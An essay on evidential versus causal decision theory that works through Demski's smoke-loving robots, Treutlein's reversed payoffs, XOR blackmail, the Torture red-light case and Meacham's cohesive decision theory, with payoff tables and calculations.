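The robots in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* can't observe the preferences that go into their reasoning, so the tickle defence doesn't apply to them. Each robot has a belief module, which holds its picture of the world, and a decision module, which combines those probabilities with the robot's utility function and picks the act that rates highest. The belief module has no access to the utility function or to the workings of the decision module. A robot therefore always acts on its preferences without knowing what they are, and can learn about them only by noticing what it does.

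### The hunter and the smoke-lovers

Half the robots are smoke-lovers, who value smoking at +10. The other half, the non-lovers, value it at −1 because of the expense. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and no other robots. The robots know all this, but they haven't seen the list, so a robot can't use its serial number to work out its type.

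| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Non-lover smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Non-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |

Each row contains an outcome that never occurs, since the hunter never spares a smoke-lover and never destroys a non-lover. A robot still needs the numbers for those outcomes because it doesn't know its type. A smoke-lover's decision module uses the first two rows, and its belief module supplies the probability of each column.

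### What EDT robots do

An EDT smoke-lover rates smoking at 10 − 100 × Pr(destroyed | smoke) and abstaining at −100 × Pr(destroyed | abstain). It prefers to smoke only if Pr(destroyed | smoke) − Pr(destroyed | abstain) is less than 0.1. This difference depends on how often each type of robot smokes. Demski assumes exploration, so every robot smokes with at least a small probability ε.

Non-lovers have no reason to smoke and do so only when exploring. If smoke-lovers also smoked only when exploring, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover would then rate smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, and would start to smoke. If smoke-lovers nearly always smoked, a smoker would almost certainly be a smoke-lover and an abstainer almost certainly not. A smoke-lover would then rate smoking at about −90 and abstaining at about 0, and would stop smoking.

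The stable point lies between these extremes, where smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the exploration rate. A robot that smokes is then a smoke-lover with probability 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Hardly any robots smoke, so one that abstains is still a smoke-lover with probability about 0.5. For smoke-lovers, smoking is worth 10 − 60 = −50 and abstaining is also worth −50, so they have no reason to change how often they smoke. Demski suggests that a little noise in their calculations would keep them at this point. Non-lovers rate smoking at −61 and abstaining at −50, so they abstain.

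A commenter on the post worked out how often smoke-lovers smoke when they make up some other share n of the robots. Below 90%, they smoke at 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²) times the exploration rate, the multiple at which smoking raises the probability of destruction from n to n + 0.1. Above 90%, that is impossible because n + 0.1 would be more than 1. Smoking is then a practically certain sign of destruction, so its expected utility is −90. Smoke-lovers have to smoke often enough that abstaining lowers the probability of destruction to 0.9, which happens when they smoke with probability 10 − 9/n. If 95% of robots are smoke-lovers, for example, they smoke about 53% of the time. The commenter's simulation gave the same results.

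Demski had objected that the correlation in the original smoking lesion problem couldn't hold among people who follow EDT. In this version, the correlation holds even though every robot follows EDT, so smoking is still bad news.

### What CDT robots do

The hunter's list doesn't depend on who smokes, so a CDT robot assigns destruction a probability of 0.5 for both acts. A CDT smoke-lover therefore values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes. The hunter destroys smoke-lovers whether or not they smoke, so it ends up with −90. EDT smoke-lovers nearly always abstain, and so nearly always end up with −100. Non-lovers abstain under both rules and get 0. An evidentialist therefore can't defend EDT by replying that EDT robots do better than CDT robots.

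Demski uses the robots to illustrate the idea that CDT compensates for an agent's ignorance by cutting the links between its act and the inputs it can't observe. A smoke-lover that knew its type would rate smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100. CDT gives −40 and −50, both too high, but the gap is still 10, and only the gap affects the choice. EDT gives −50 for both, so there is no gap. Demski hoped someone could make the argument precise, perhaps even in a form that would persuade an EDT agent.

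### Is there an earlier standpoint that helps?

The robots threaten Demski's conjecture only if choosing a policy in advance doesn't solve their problem. He thinks it doesn't, because they can't choose from a position of greater ignorance, or at least not from a useful one. They haven't observed anything yet, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act, and an updateless EDT robot would repeat the calculation above.

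A richer policy could assign an act to each type. Someone could choose among the four such policies before any robots exist, scoring each robot's result by that robot's own preferences.

| Policy | Average result |
|---|---|
| Only smoke-lovers smoke | −45 |
| Both types smoke | −45.5 |
| Neither type smokes | −50 |
| Only non-lovers smoke | −50.5 |

The best policy is for smoke-lovers to smoke and non-lovers to abstain. This person doesn't need causal reasoning to find it, because choosing a policy gives no evidence about how many smoke-lovers there will be. If this is the right standpoint, the smoking case doesn't refute the conjecture.

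However, no robot could ever have chosen from that standpoint. A robot has its preferences from the moment it exists, and this person is choosing to satisfy preferences that no robot has yet. A robot that ranked the four policies by its actual preferences would get a different answer. A smoke-lover would most like both types to smoke, which it values at −40, and a non-lover would most like neither to smoke, which it values at −50. A robot's choice of policy would then be evidence of its type, and EDT would face its original problem again.

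Another commenter tried to avoid this by letting each robot hand over its decision to a program that can consult the robot's true utility function, and thought both types might then choose to become CDT agents. Someone replied that a non-lover would have a reason not to, because it thinks it might be a smoke-lover. If it is one, the program would smoke, which is a waste of money by the non-lover's present preferences. The non-lover would rather give the program a fixed dislike of smoking, but doing that would also be evidence of its type. The first commenter agreed and called the whole setting quite confusing.

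Demski's claim seems right for the robots themselves. A defender of the conjecture could insist that the manufacturer's standpoint is the right one, and a manufacturer who wanted satisfied robots would certainly build smoke-lovers that smoke. But that concerns which robots to build, and the original problem was what a robot should do once it exists.

### Reversing the payoffs

In a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Johannes Treutlein replied that the same kind of ignorance can be used to argue against CDT. Treutlein kept the two types and the hunter but changed the payoffs. These robots don't care whether they live or die. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy but later makes it terribly ill, which lowers its payoff by 100, so smoking is worthwhile only for a smoke-lover that dies before the illness starts. Non-lovers always hate smoking.

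| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Non-lover smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Non-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |

A CDT smoke-lover gives itself an even chance of destruction whether or not it smokes. It rates smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstaining at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−100) = −50, so it smokes. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that a non-lover would never choose to smoke, so if it smokes it must be a smoke-lover and the hunter will destroy it. It rates smoking at −90 and abstaining at no worse than −50, so it abstains. The hunter destroys smoke-lovers even if they abstain, so the EDT robot ends up 10 worse off than the CDT robot.

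Here are the ratings that a smoke-lover gives to smoking and abstaining, in that order, in the two cases:

| | If it knew its type | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's payoffs | −90, −100 | −40, −50 | −50, −50 |
| Treutlein's payoffs | +10, 0 | −40, 0 | +10, 0 |

CDT succeeds with Demski's payoffs because a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking whether or not the hunter destroys it, so smoking stays 10 better whatever probabilities the robot gives the two possibilities. With Treutlein's payoffs, smoking is better by 10 in one case and worse by 90 in the other. The better act then depends on the probabilities, and CDT uses probabilities that ignore what the act reveals. Ignoring this evidence is a safe way to make up for a missing input when the same act is best whatever that input is, but otherwise it can lead to the wrong act.

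### The magic sword

One commenter thought that CDT gets Treutlein's case right and retold it to make this easier to see. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, who don't necessarily know which they are. A magic sword guides good people to heroic deeds but gives evil people extreme, lifelong itching. By a good person's values, taking the sword is worth 10 if the taker is good and −90 if the taker is evil. By an evil person's values, which give no weight to heroism, it is worth 0 and −100. The 0 replaces a −100 in Treutlein's table that the commenter thought should have been 0. The commenter argued that if most people in the kingdom are evil, anyone who doesn't know their own type would be foolish to pick up the sword.

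The commenter accepted that a real person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding the sword and infer that they are good. The robots don't have that extra information. The commenter saw a strong intuitive case for leaving the sword alone in a society where people learn about themselves only by seeing what they finally do.

I think the two sides disagree because they are imagining different kingdoms. Suppose good and evil people are equally common. If good people regularly take the sword and evil people take it only by accident, someone who takes it is almost certainly good and has little to fear. If everybody takes it only by accident, someone who takes it is equally likely to be good or evil. Exploration makes both kingdoms stable under EDT. A good person prefers to take the sword only when more than 90% of takers are good, so good people must take it more than nine times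 as often as evil people do. Treutlein's calculation assumes that smoke-lovers already smoke often, while the commenter's intuition fits a kingdom where hardly anyone takes the sword. Under CDT, it is better to leave the sword in both kingdoms, so good people in the first kingdom give up a benefit they could safely have had. Under EDT, they get that benefit only if they already take the sword regularly.

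### Two states of knowledge in one sum

Treutlein attributed EDT's trouble with the original robots to an inconsistency in how they calculate. A smoke-lover works out how likely it is to be a non-lover, but then values that possibility using a smoke-lover's preferences. The module that computes probabilities doesn't have access to the robot's preferences, but the one that computes utilities does. This is how an act can give the robot indirect information about its own utility function. Treutlein doubted that the trouble comes from EDT's inability to condition on every input, since an agent that can't condition on something just fails to take it into account, which needn't be a problem in itself.

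A consistent calculation would value each possibility by the preferences that the robot would have if that possibility were true. With S₁ for being a smoke-lover, S₂ for being a non-lover, and U₁ and U₂ for their utility functions, the formula is:

E(U | a) = Pr(S₁ | a) × E(U₁ | S₁, a) + Pr(S₂ | a) × E(U₂ | S₂, a)

Both types now get the same ratings, so they act alike and their acts are not evidence of their type. With Demski's payoffs, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining is worth −50. With Treutlein's, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 and abstaining is worth 0. EDT and CDT agree in both cases.

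Under the consistent formula, a robot's own preferences no longer affect what it does. With Demski's payoffs, every robot smokes, including the non-lovers, who lose 1 by doing so. With Treutlein's payoffs, every robot abstains, including the smoke-lovers, who could have had 10. The inconsistent formula lets the two types act differently, and with each set of payoffs, one of the two rules then gives both types their best result. Treutlein correctly identifies why the rules disagree, but it doesn't follow that a robot would be better off with the consistent formula.

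The robots' uncertainty about their own desires weakens them as evidence that rational choice needs causal reasoning. Someone who is unsure whether they have a lesion can consistently value both possibilities by their present desires, but a robot that is unsure about its desires can't, because in one of the possibilities it lacks the desires it is using.

### Evidence that CDT discards

Treutlein's example and other considerations nearly persuaded Demski to give up on CDT. In October 2017, he gave a more everyday example of the same fault. An absent-minded football fan can never remember which team is their favourite, but when they buy a team's mug on impulse, it is almost always their favourite team's. They love having their own team's mug and hate having another's.

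Suppose there are four teams, the right mug is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, and the fan picks the right mug in 95% of purchases. Under EDT, the expected utility of buying a mug is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. CDT treats the favourite team as an unobserved cause of the choice and gives each mug a one-in-four chance of being right. The expected utility of buying any given mug is then 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5, so a fan who follows CDT doesn't buy one.

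To explain how a fan who follows EDT could have such reliable impulses, Demski supposes that the fan's calculation adds a tiny bonus to the value of the favourite team's mug, too small to matter except in a tie. The mugs otherwise look equally good to the fan, so the bonus settles the choice.

CDT might cause similar trouble for a computer that has to detect its own faults. A cosmic ray can change the result of a calculation, and a very odd decision may be a sign that this has happened. An agent that noticed the sign could shut itself down safely. But CDT may remove the link between the decision and the fault, and then the agent wouldn't infer the fault from the decision. Demski adds that the proper protection against cosmic rays is redundant hardware, not a better decision theory.

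He came to think that poor self-knowledge can't justify CDT in general, because CDT corrects for some failures of self-knowledge but EDT handles others better. EDT goes wrong when it treats evidence as influence. CDT avoids that error by ignoring the evidence, even when it is good. The robots therefore still count against updateless EDT, which leaves smoke-lovers 10 worse off for no benefit, but they don't show that CDT should replace it.

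These agents are also artificial, since Demski had to remove all of their introspection to make the two rules differ. He looked for hidden inputs that a well-designed agent might have too, and the researcher Sam Eisenstat suggested the consistency of the logic that an agent reasons with. Causalists also have an argument that doesn't rely on agents without introspection. Vassend argues that causal information is indispensable in common scenarios, and that even sophisticated versions of EDT can't adequately model its role there.

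### Keeping the evidence without claiming the influence

Demski's first response to Treutlein was to look for a rule that learns from an act without treating the act as a way to change one's type. He proposed that an agent with two options choose the one with the larger "gain":

Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(b))

The agent first treats *a* as evidence about itself. Keeping what it has learned, it then compares the result of *a* with the result of an intervention that replaces *a* with *b*, the other option. With Demski's payoffs, a smoke-lover's gain is +10 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, so it smokes.

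Demski thought that the rule also handled Treutlein's payoffs, with a gain of 10 for smoking and 0 for abstaining. Treutlein pointed out that the second figure was wrong. If p is the probability of being a smoke-lover given that one abstains, the gain from abstaining is 0 − [10p − 90(1 − p)] = 90 − 100p. Half the robots are smoke-lovers, and they smoke at least as often as the others, so p is at most 0.5. The gain from abstaining is therefore at least 40, which is more than the gain of 10 from smoking. Under the rule, smoke-lovers therefore abstain, as they do under CDT.

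Demski conceded the point. He had already called the rule too ad hoc to be right. Treutlein also noted that the rule resembles Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, and suspected that such a rule could produce circular preferences, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

In October Demski tried a different rule, which he later recognised as ratifiability in Skyrms's sense. With his own payoffs it gives the answer he wanted, because smoking is the only ratifiable choice for a smoke-lover and abstaining is the only one for a non-lover.

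With Treutlein's payoffs, both acts can satisfy the rule when the agent is a smoke-lover. If it supposes that it smokes, it concludes that it is a smoke-lover, and smoking beats abstaining 10 to 0. If it supposes that it abstains, it remains unsure of its type, and abstaining beats smoking 0 to −40. Even more choices satisfy the rule for the football fan, who can buy any of the mugs or nothing. The rule allows the right choice in these cases but doesn't single it out.

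The agent could pick whichever passing choice has the highest expected utility, but Demski found that this can bring back EDT's original mistake. Suppose Treutlein's smoke-lovers also hate being smoke-lovers, and value it at −1,000. A smoke-lover that smokes learns that it is one and expects 10 − 1,000 = −990. One that abstains still thinks there is a 50% chance that it is a smoke-lover, and expects 0.5 × (−1,000) = −500. It would therefore abstain, giving up 10 to avoid learning that it is a smoke-lover.

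Demski's next idea was to use CDT to decide between the passing choices, since smoking doesn't turn anyone into a smoke-lover. But CDT needs a probability that the agent is a smoke-lover, and that probability depends on which choice the agent supposes it has made. CDT then favours whichever choice the agent supposes, whether smoking or abstaining. Demski concluded that there is apparently no separate answer to how to pick a passing choice, because it is the same problem as choosing an act.

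## Choosing a policy before the news arrives

Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help Demski's robots, because they haven't observed anything they could set aside. It matters a lot to agents who fully know their own preferences but have just received some news. In several well-known cases, such an agent, if it follows EDT, will spend money only to make the news look better.

As Isaacs and Levinstein recount, David Lewis charged EDT in 1981 with an irrational policy of managing the news, one that "commends the ostrich as rational". Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, describes the fault as favouring acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. Jeffrey replied, in a passage Gallow quotes, that preferring something as news is the same as preferring it as an act, "for you make the news". That is true of exam results,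 which a student can improve by studying, but it is much less convincing when the news is about something that has already happened.

Arif Ahmed has defended EDT against the ostrich charge by defining the charge more narrowly. He counts a theory as like the ostrich if it recommends tampering directly with one's beliefs, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend the pill, but they think it recommends other things just as foolish.

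### XOR blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a software agent that trades on the stock market. The agent assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known to be honest and can predict the agent perfectly from its source code finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay when it gets the message. The message explains this procedure. The case is now usually called XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or" (XOR), the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

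*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, retells the story with smaller sums. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor's letter asks her for $1,000, and it arrives only if she has termites or will pay, but not both. In a short entry called *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail". He has a point, since the predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to.

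Once she has the letter, only two possibilities remain. Either she pays and has no termites, or she refuses and has them. Her conditional expected utilities are therefore:

Pay: −$1,000

Refuse: −$1,000,000

An EDT agent pays. A CDT agent refuses, because whether there were termites was already settled before the predictor wrote the letter. If it gives termites a probability of t after reading the letter, it values paying at −$1,000,000t − $1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000t, so refusing is $1,000 better whatever t is.

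### The same choice before the letter

Now suppose that she chooses her policy before any letter arrives, and thinks termites have probability q. There are four cases:

| | Termites (probability q) | No termites (probability 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | No letter, −$1,000,000 | Letter, −$1,000 |
| Policy of refusing | Letter, −$1,000,000 | No letter, $0 |

Her policy affects which letters she gets, but it has no effect on the termites and is no evidence about them. An EDT agent that chooses at this point therefore calculates:

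Policy of paying: −$1,000,000q − $1,000(1 − q)

Policy of refusing: −$1,000,000q

A policy of paying costs $1,000 × (1 − q) more on average than a policy of refusing, and it prevents nothing. If q is 1%, paying is worth −$10,990 and refusing is worth −$10,000. With the original sums, paying loses $100.2 million on average and refusing loses $0.6 million. An agent known to pay gets the researcher's message 99.6% of the time.

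The table also shows what goes wrong after the letter arrives. Only the two cells that contain a letter are left, and they lie in different columns, so EDT compares a house without termites to a house with them and counts the difference in favour of paying. Before the letter arrives, EDT compares whole rows, and each row contains the same share of infested houses.

EDT and CDT give a policy π the same rating whenever Pr(K | π) = Pr(K), meaning the policy is no evidence about the upstream facts K. This condition holds before the letter arrives but fails afterwards, because the letter connects the termites with what the agent is about to do.

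### Why self-knowledge doesn't help

*Functional Decision Theory* points out that the tickle defence doesn't help in XOR blackmail, where an EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly.

A causal graph explains the failure. Soares and Fallenstein's has four variables: the scandal, the researcher's decision to send the message, the payment and the agent's utility. That is enough to apply CDT, because the only causal fact it uses is that paying doesn't influence the scandal. Demski wanted a graph that also let him compare EDT, but at first he couldn't find one because the letter seemed to be both a cause and an effect of the act. The difficulty goes away if the letter depends on whatever will determine the act, instead of on the act itself.

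Suppose the homeowner's response to a letter depends on her strategy and on a random event, the exploration bit, that occasionally makes her do the opposite of what her strategy prescribes. The predictor knows both. Arrows run from the termites, the strategy and the exploration bit to the letter, and from the letter, the strategy and the exploration bit to the act. Her loss depends on the act and the termites. No arrow runs from the act to the termites.

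The exploration bit and the termites are independent until the letter arrives. They are like the two switches, one on each floor, for a staircase light that is on when exactly one switch is up. Someone who can't see the light learns nothing about one switch from the other, but once they see that the light is on, they can work out the position of either switch from the other. The agent has seen the letter, which links the exploration bit and the termites in the same way.

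Suppose a homeowner knows that she refuses 99% of the time. The letter may have come because she has termites and will refuse as usual, or because she has no termites and is about to pay in one of her rare deviations. Paying is still a certain sign that the house is sound, so even knowing her strategy, she still rates paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000. Demski's theorem doesn't apply because it requires the strategy to be the only direct cause of the act, and here the exploration bit is also a direct cause. Demski didn't think this made the case unfair to EDT.

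The result would be different if the predictor knew only her strategy. A homeowner who nearly always pays would then get letters only when she had no termites, so she could refuse one at no risk. A homeowner who nearly always refuses would get letters only when she had termites, so paying would waste $1,000. Either way, an EDT agent that knew its strategy would rate refusing higher. But such a predictor would occasionally send a false letter, when the homeowner acted out of character, and in the story the letters are always true.

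*Functional Decision Theory* also denies that ratifiability could save the EDT agent, since the agent pays even if it knows that it will pay. Whether this is right depends on how ratifiability is defined. If the agent supposes that it has decided to pay, and treats a last-minute refusal as further evidence of termites, then paying is ratifiable. Under Skyrms's definition, paying is not ratifiable, because an agent that has learned that it pays knows that it has no termites, and by the causal calculation it would save $1,000 by refusing. This doesn't help the evidentialist much, since the right answer comes from the causal calculation.

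An EDT agent can still avoid paying if it is completely certain that it will refuse, because paying then has probability zero and the agent has nothing to compare refusing with. *Functional Decision Theory* rejects this solution, using the philosopher James Joyce's argument that a theory can't claim to identify rational choices if somebody has to find the best act first and then convince the agent that it will take it.

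### The red light

XOR blackmail needs a predictor with remarkable powers. Isaacs and Levinstein designed Torture as a case against EDT that doesn't need one. John's captors privately toss a fair coin. They will release him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. While he waits, he sees a light in each of two rounds. If the coin landed tails, each light is red with probability 0.9 and green with probability 0.1. If it landed heads, these probabilities are reversed.

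Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light is sure to be red. If he is already in the second round, he just loses the dollar. His captors erase his memory after each round, so he can't tell which round he is in. He is certain that he will decide the same way every time he sees red. He cares a little about money and a great deal about avoiding torture. He now sees a red light.

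Paying has no effect on the torture. But if John is the sort of person who pays, the light in front of him may be red only because he rigged it in the previous round, and a rigged light gives no information about the coin. Paying is therefore evidence that this red light is less alarming than it looks, which EDT counts in favour of paying.

The size of the effect depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in, which is a disputed question. The authors get round most of the dispute with a second coin. If it lands heads, the first light is bright and the second is dim; if it lands tails, the order is reversed. John can then never have exactly the same experience twice. Suppose that he sees a dim red light. The probability that a dim red light appears at some point is:

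| | Coin landed tails | Coin landed heads |
|---|---|---|
| John pays | 0.945 | 0.145 |
| John refuses | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The bottom row is the chance that any one light is red. In the top row, the dim light comes first half the time, and its chance of being red after tails is then 0.9. The other half of the time it comes second. It is then red if the first light was red, because John rigged the device, or if the first was green and the second was red anyway. That chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the average over the two cases is 0.945. The same steps give 0.145 after heads.

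Since heads and tails are equally likely, the probability of torture given a dim red light is 0.945 ÷ (0.945 + 0.145), or about 0.867, if John pays. If he refuses, the probability is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. Paying lowers this probability by 0.033 and costs him at most $2 in total. An EDT agent will therefore pay if it would give more than about $61 to avoid being tortured.

### When both acts carry the same news

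Without the second coin, John can escape this conclusion by updating his beliefs with a rule called compartmentalized conditionalization. On seeing red, he rules out the possible worlds in which he never sees red and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others. He then divides each world's probability equally among the moments in it when he sees red.

Under this rule, John's belief about the coin depends only on whether he sees red at least once. The probability of that is 0.99 after tails and 0.19 after heads. Paying doesn't change either figure, because it affects the second light only when the first was already red. The probability of torture is therefore 0.495 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.839, whether he pays or not, so an EDT agent keeps its dollar.

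This defence fails with the second coin, because John now knows that he sees a dim red light at least once, and paying changes how probable that is. The rule gives the same answers as ordinary conditioning, 0.867 and 0.9, so an EDT agent that uses it pays after all.

There are also independent reasons to doubt the rule. Isaacs and Levinstein say that most philosophers reject the principle behind it, which is that only information about what the world is like should change one's beliefs about what the world is like. In their example, the captors replace each green flash with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red. John is then certain to see both colours at some point, so under this principle he learns nothing about the coin from the flashes, which is very hard to believe. Researchers still study EDT combined with rules of this family, and Tewolde, Oesterheld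 and colleagues (2023) examine one such combination as an alternative to choosing the best plan in advance.

### Torture seen in advance

If John chooses his policy before the first light, his choice is no evidence about how the fair coin lands. He therefore expects torture with probability 1/2 whether he plans to pay or to refuse, and the two policies differ only in how much money they cost him.

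The first light is red with probability 0.5, averaged over heads and tails. If John's policy is to pay, the second light is red with probability (0.99 + 0.19) ÷ 2 = 0.59. He pays each time he sees red, so the policy costs him $1.09 on average and gains him nothing. An updateless EDT agent therefore refuses to pay, and it can reach this decision without working out how likely John should think it is that he is in each round.

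The advance view also explains the apparent benefit of paying. Payers are tortured as often as refusers but see more red lights, so each red light is a weaker sign of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer who gets a warning from a company the day before each attack. For an extra fee, the company will also send false warnings at random, which makes each warning less worrying. Nobody should want this service, and EDT doesn't recommend buying it for the future either, since the risk of a migraine stays the same. But a customer who has just had a warning would be glad to learn that they had bought it in the past. Similarly, in Torture, John pays now to get evidence that he paid before.

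The paper concludes that EDT is flawed and that Lewis was right to accuse it of managing the news, but argues that he chose the wrong example. Newcomb's problem doesn't establish the charge, because other theories recommend one-boxing for reasons that have nothing to do with news. The paper also argues that evidentialists can't appeal to their favourite argument, "Why ain'cha rich?", in Torture. Refusers foreseeably do better than payers in that case, so the argument counts against EDT.

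The paper also claims that the tickle defence plainly fails here, because what matters is John's choice and not any feeling before it. This is less clear than the paper suggests. Suppose John knows that he always refuses, apart from rare random slips. If he slips now, that is no sign that he slipped in the other round, so it gives him no reason to think that he rigged the light. Both acts then give him the same evidence about the coin, and EDT tells him to keep the dollar. The example rules this out by assuming John is certain that he decides the same way each time, so that even his slips must match. According to the paper, he needn't be completely certain, but the argument still requires some of the correlation to remain once he knows his own strategy.

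Isaacs and Levinstein consider Torture a stronger case than XOR blackmail because John predicts only himself and directly tampers with a signal. Torture is the more natural story, and it works against anyone who is still deciding. But XOR blackmail looks stronger against an EDT agent that knows its own strategy, because the correlation in that case follows from the truth of the letter.

### Paying not to know

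An EDT agent may also pay to avoid information that would change its later choices. In Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box before it chooses, unless it pays them $1. Once the agent has seen inside, EDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the opaque one holds. A reliable predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent pays to stay ignorant, it will take only the opaque box and very probably find $1 million, so it pays.

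Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, reach a similar result for a version in which looking into the box is optional. Their evidential agents avoid looking, while their causal agent is indifferent because it will take both boxes whether or not it looks.

Isaacs and Levinstein regard Optional Newcomb as less damaging than Torture. Paying the dollar at least stops the agent from making a later choice that it already regards as a mistake, whereas John has no later choice to prevent. An updateless EDT agent could save the dollar by planning to take one box whatever the experimenters show it. But it would then have to leave $1,000 behind in plain sight, even on the rare occasions when the other box was empty, and a causalist will find that harder to accept than paying the dollar.

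Advance choice also helps in a case that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised and Meacham (2010) discusses in *Binding and Its Consequences*. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An EDT agent then bets on the Red Sox every time, because that bet pays more if it wins and loses less if it loses. It can expect to be $7 down after ten games. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and can expect to be $7 up. If the EDT agent chose its bets before hearing from the predictor, it would also back the Yankees and could expect to be $7 up.

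Isaacs and Levinstein find this example odd, both because the prediction is about winning a bet and because the argument concerns only what tends to happen in the long run. But the mechanism is the same as in XOR blackmail. The agent's bet has no connection with the result of the game until the agent hears a prediction that depends on both.

### A plan can be news too

An agent that considers whole policies can still manage the news. Everitt and colleagues compare two ways of extending EDT to a series of choices, one that conditions only on the next act and one that conditions on everything the agent plans to do. Both also condition on what the agent has already observed. Both would therefore pay in XOR blackmail once the letter has arrived, because only one choice remains. They prove that the distinction disappears for CDT, since intervening on a future act gives no evidence about anything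 earlier.

Conditioning on the whole plan can even lead to a worse decision than conditioning only on the next act. In one example, a parasite attracts its hosts to cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten that it would enjoy petting. Both kinds of EDT agent would refuse to pet the kitten, because petting it is a sign of infection. The agent that conditions only on its next act goes to the doctor, but the one that conditions on its whole plan concludes from its plan not to pet any kittens that it is probably healthy, and stays at home.

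An updateless EDT agent could make the same mistake, because the parasite was there before the agent chose its policy. The policy would then be evidence about the parasite, and the condition Pr(K | π) = Pr(K) would fail. An evidentialist can answer with the tickle defence, since someone who is attracted to cats can usually tell. That is a reasonable answer to this example, but it relies on self-knowledge, which the evidentialist still needs for correlations that already exist when the agent chooses its policy. Choosing in advance only deals with correlations that an observation creates.

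### Cohesive decision theory

Evidentialists can reply to Isaacs and Levinstein that XOR blackmail and Torture refute only the version of EDT that chooses one act at a time. If the agent had used EDT to commit itself beforehand, it would have kept its money. Meacham accepts only one of the two ways to develop this reply.

Meacham rejects what he calls the Binding Principle, which he finds in a paper by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Under this principle, a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if only agents who can't bind themselves to a plan suffer it. Meacham objects that an agent who can bind itself faces a different problem, with more options. Saying that John would have been fine in some other situation doesn't defend the advice he gets in his cell.

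What he proposes instead is cohesive decision theory, his rule that agents should do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to. In his terms, a comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem. The rule scores each strategy s by adding up over all possible worlds w:

Σ_w ic(w : s) × iu(w)

Here iu(w) is the utility that the agent initially gave to the world w, and ic(w : s) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that the agent follows s. The theory is evidential if we read ic(w : s) as a conditional probability and causal if we read it as a causal one. These two versions correspond closely to updateless EDT and updateless CDT, and both refuse to pay in XOR blackmail and Torture.

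The agent only has to work out now what it would have chosen to commit to. It doesn't need willpower, foresight or an earlier plan. It still takes account of what it has learned, since the strategy may assign different acts to different states of information. Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing this way. An agent that selects a whole policy can always choose the one that responds to each observation as an ordinary agent would, so it has every option the ordinary agent has and more.

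An obvious objection is that people should act on what they believe now, not on what they believed before they had any evidence. Meacham answers that this assumes the standard account of what is reasonable, which he disputes. He thinks we should judge a decision theory by whether its advice is intuitively correct. His answer shows that the objection isn't decisive, but it also means that support for the theory depends on its advice in particular cases. Its advice about John's red light seems right, but most people are less convinced that someone who has lost a coin toss should hand over money for the sake of a prize they could have had only if they had won.

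### What causalists get without stepping back

Causalists have the simpler response that CDT refuses to pay in both cases, without any change of timing or theory of initial beliefs. Calculating in advance gives the right answer only because a policy, unlike an act after the news, is no evidence about the termites or the coin. CDT reaches the same answer directly by ignoring the evidence that the act provides.

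This is a good reply, because the evidentialist has only found another way to reach a verdict that causal reasoning already supplied. The evidentialist can still say that their way uses only conditional probabilities. Anyone who knows how probable each cell is given each policy can fill in the table of policies and letters without deciding what influences what.

*Functional Decision Theory* also finds the causal agent's reasoning strange. If a CDT homeowner has termites and refuses to pay, she will think that had she paid, the letter would still have come and the termites would still have been there. The letter would then have been false, although she knows that the predictor is never wrong. This needn't trouble a causalist, because she only wants to know whether paying would get rid of the termites, and it wouldn't.

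A more serious difficulty is that CDT agents sometimes need to choose from the earlier standpoint too. Soares and Fallenstein describe a second researcher, who has a computer virus that would cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million. Once it is released, the agent can stop it only by paying $100 million within a day. The researcher releases the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay. After the release, paying loses $100 million and refusing loses at least $150 million, so CDT and EDT agents both pay. Because they would pay, the researcher releases the virus, whereas an agent with a policy of refusing never faces the threat.

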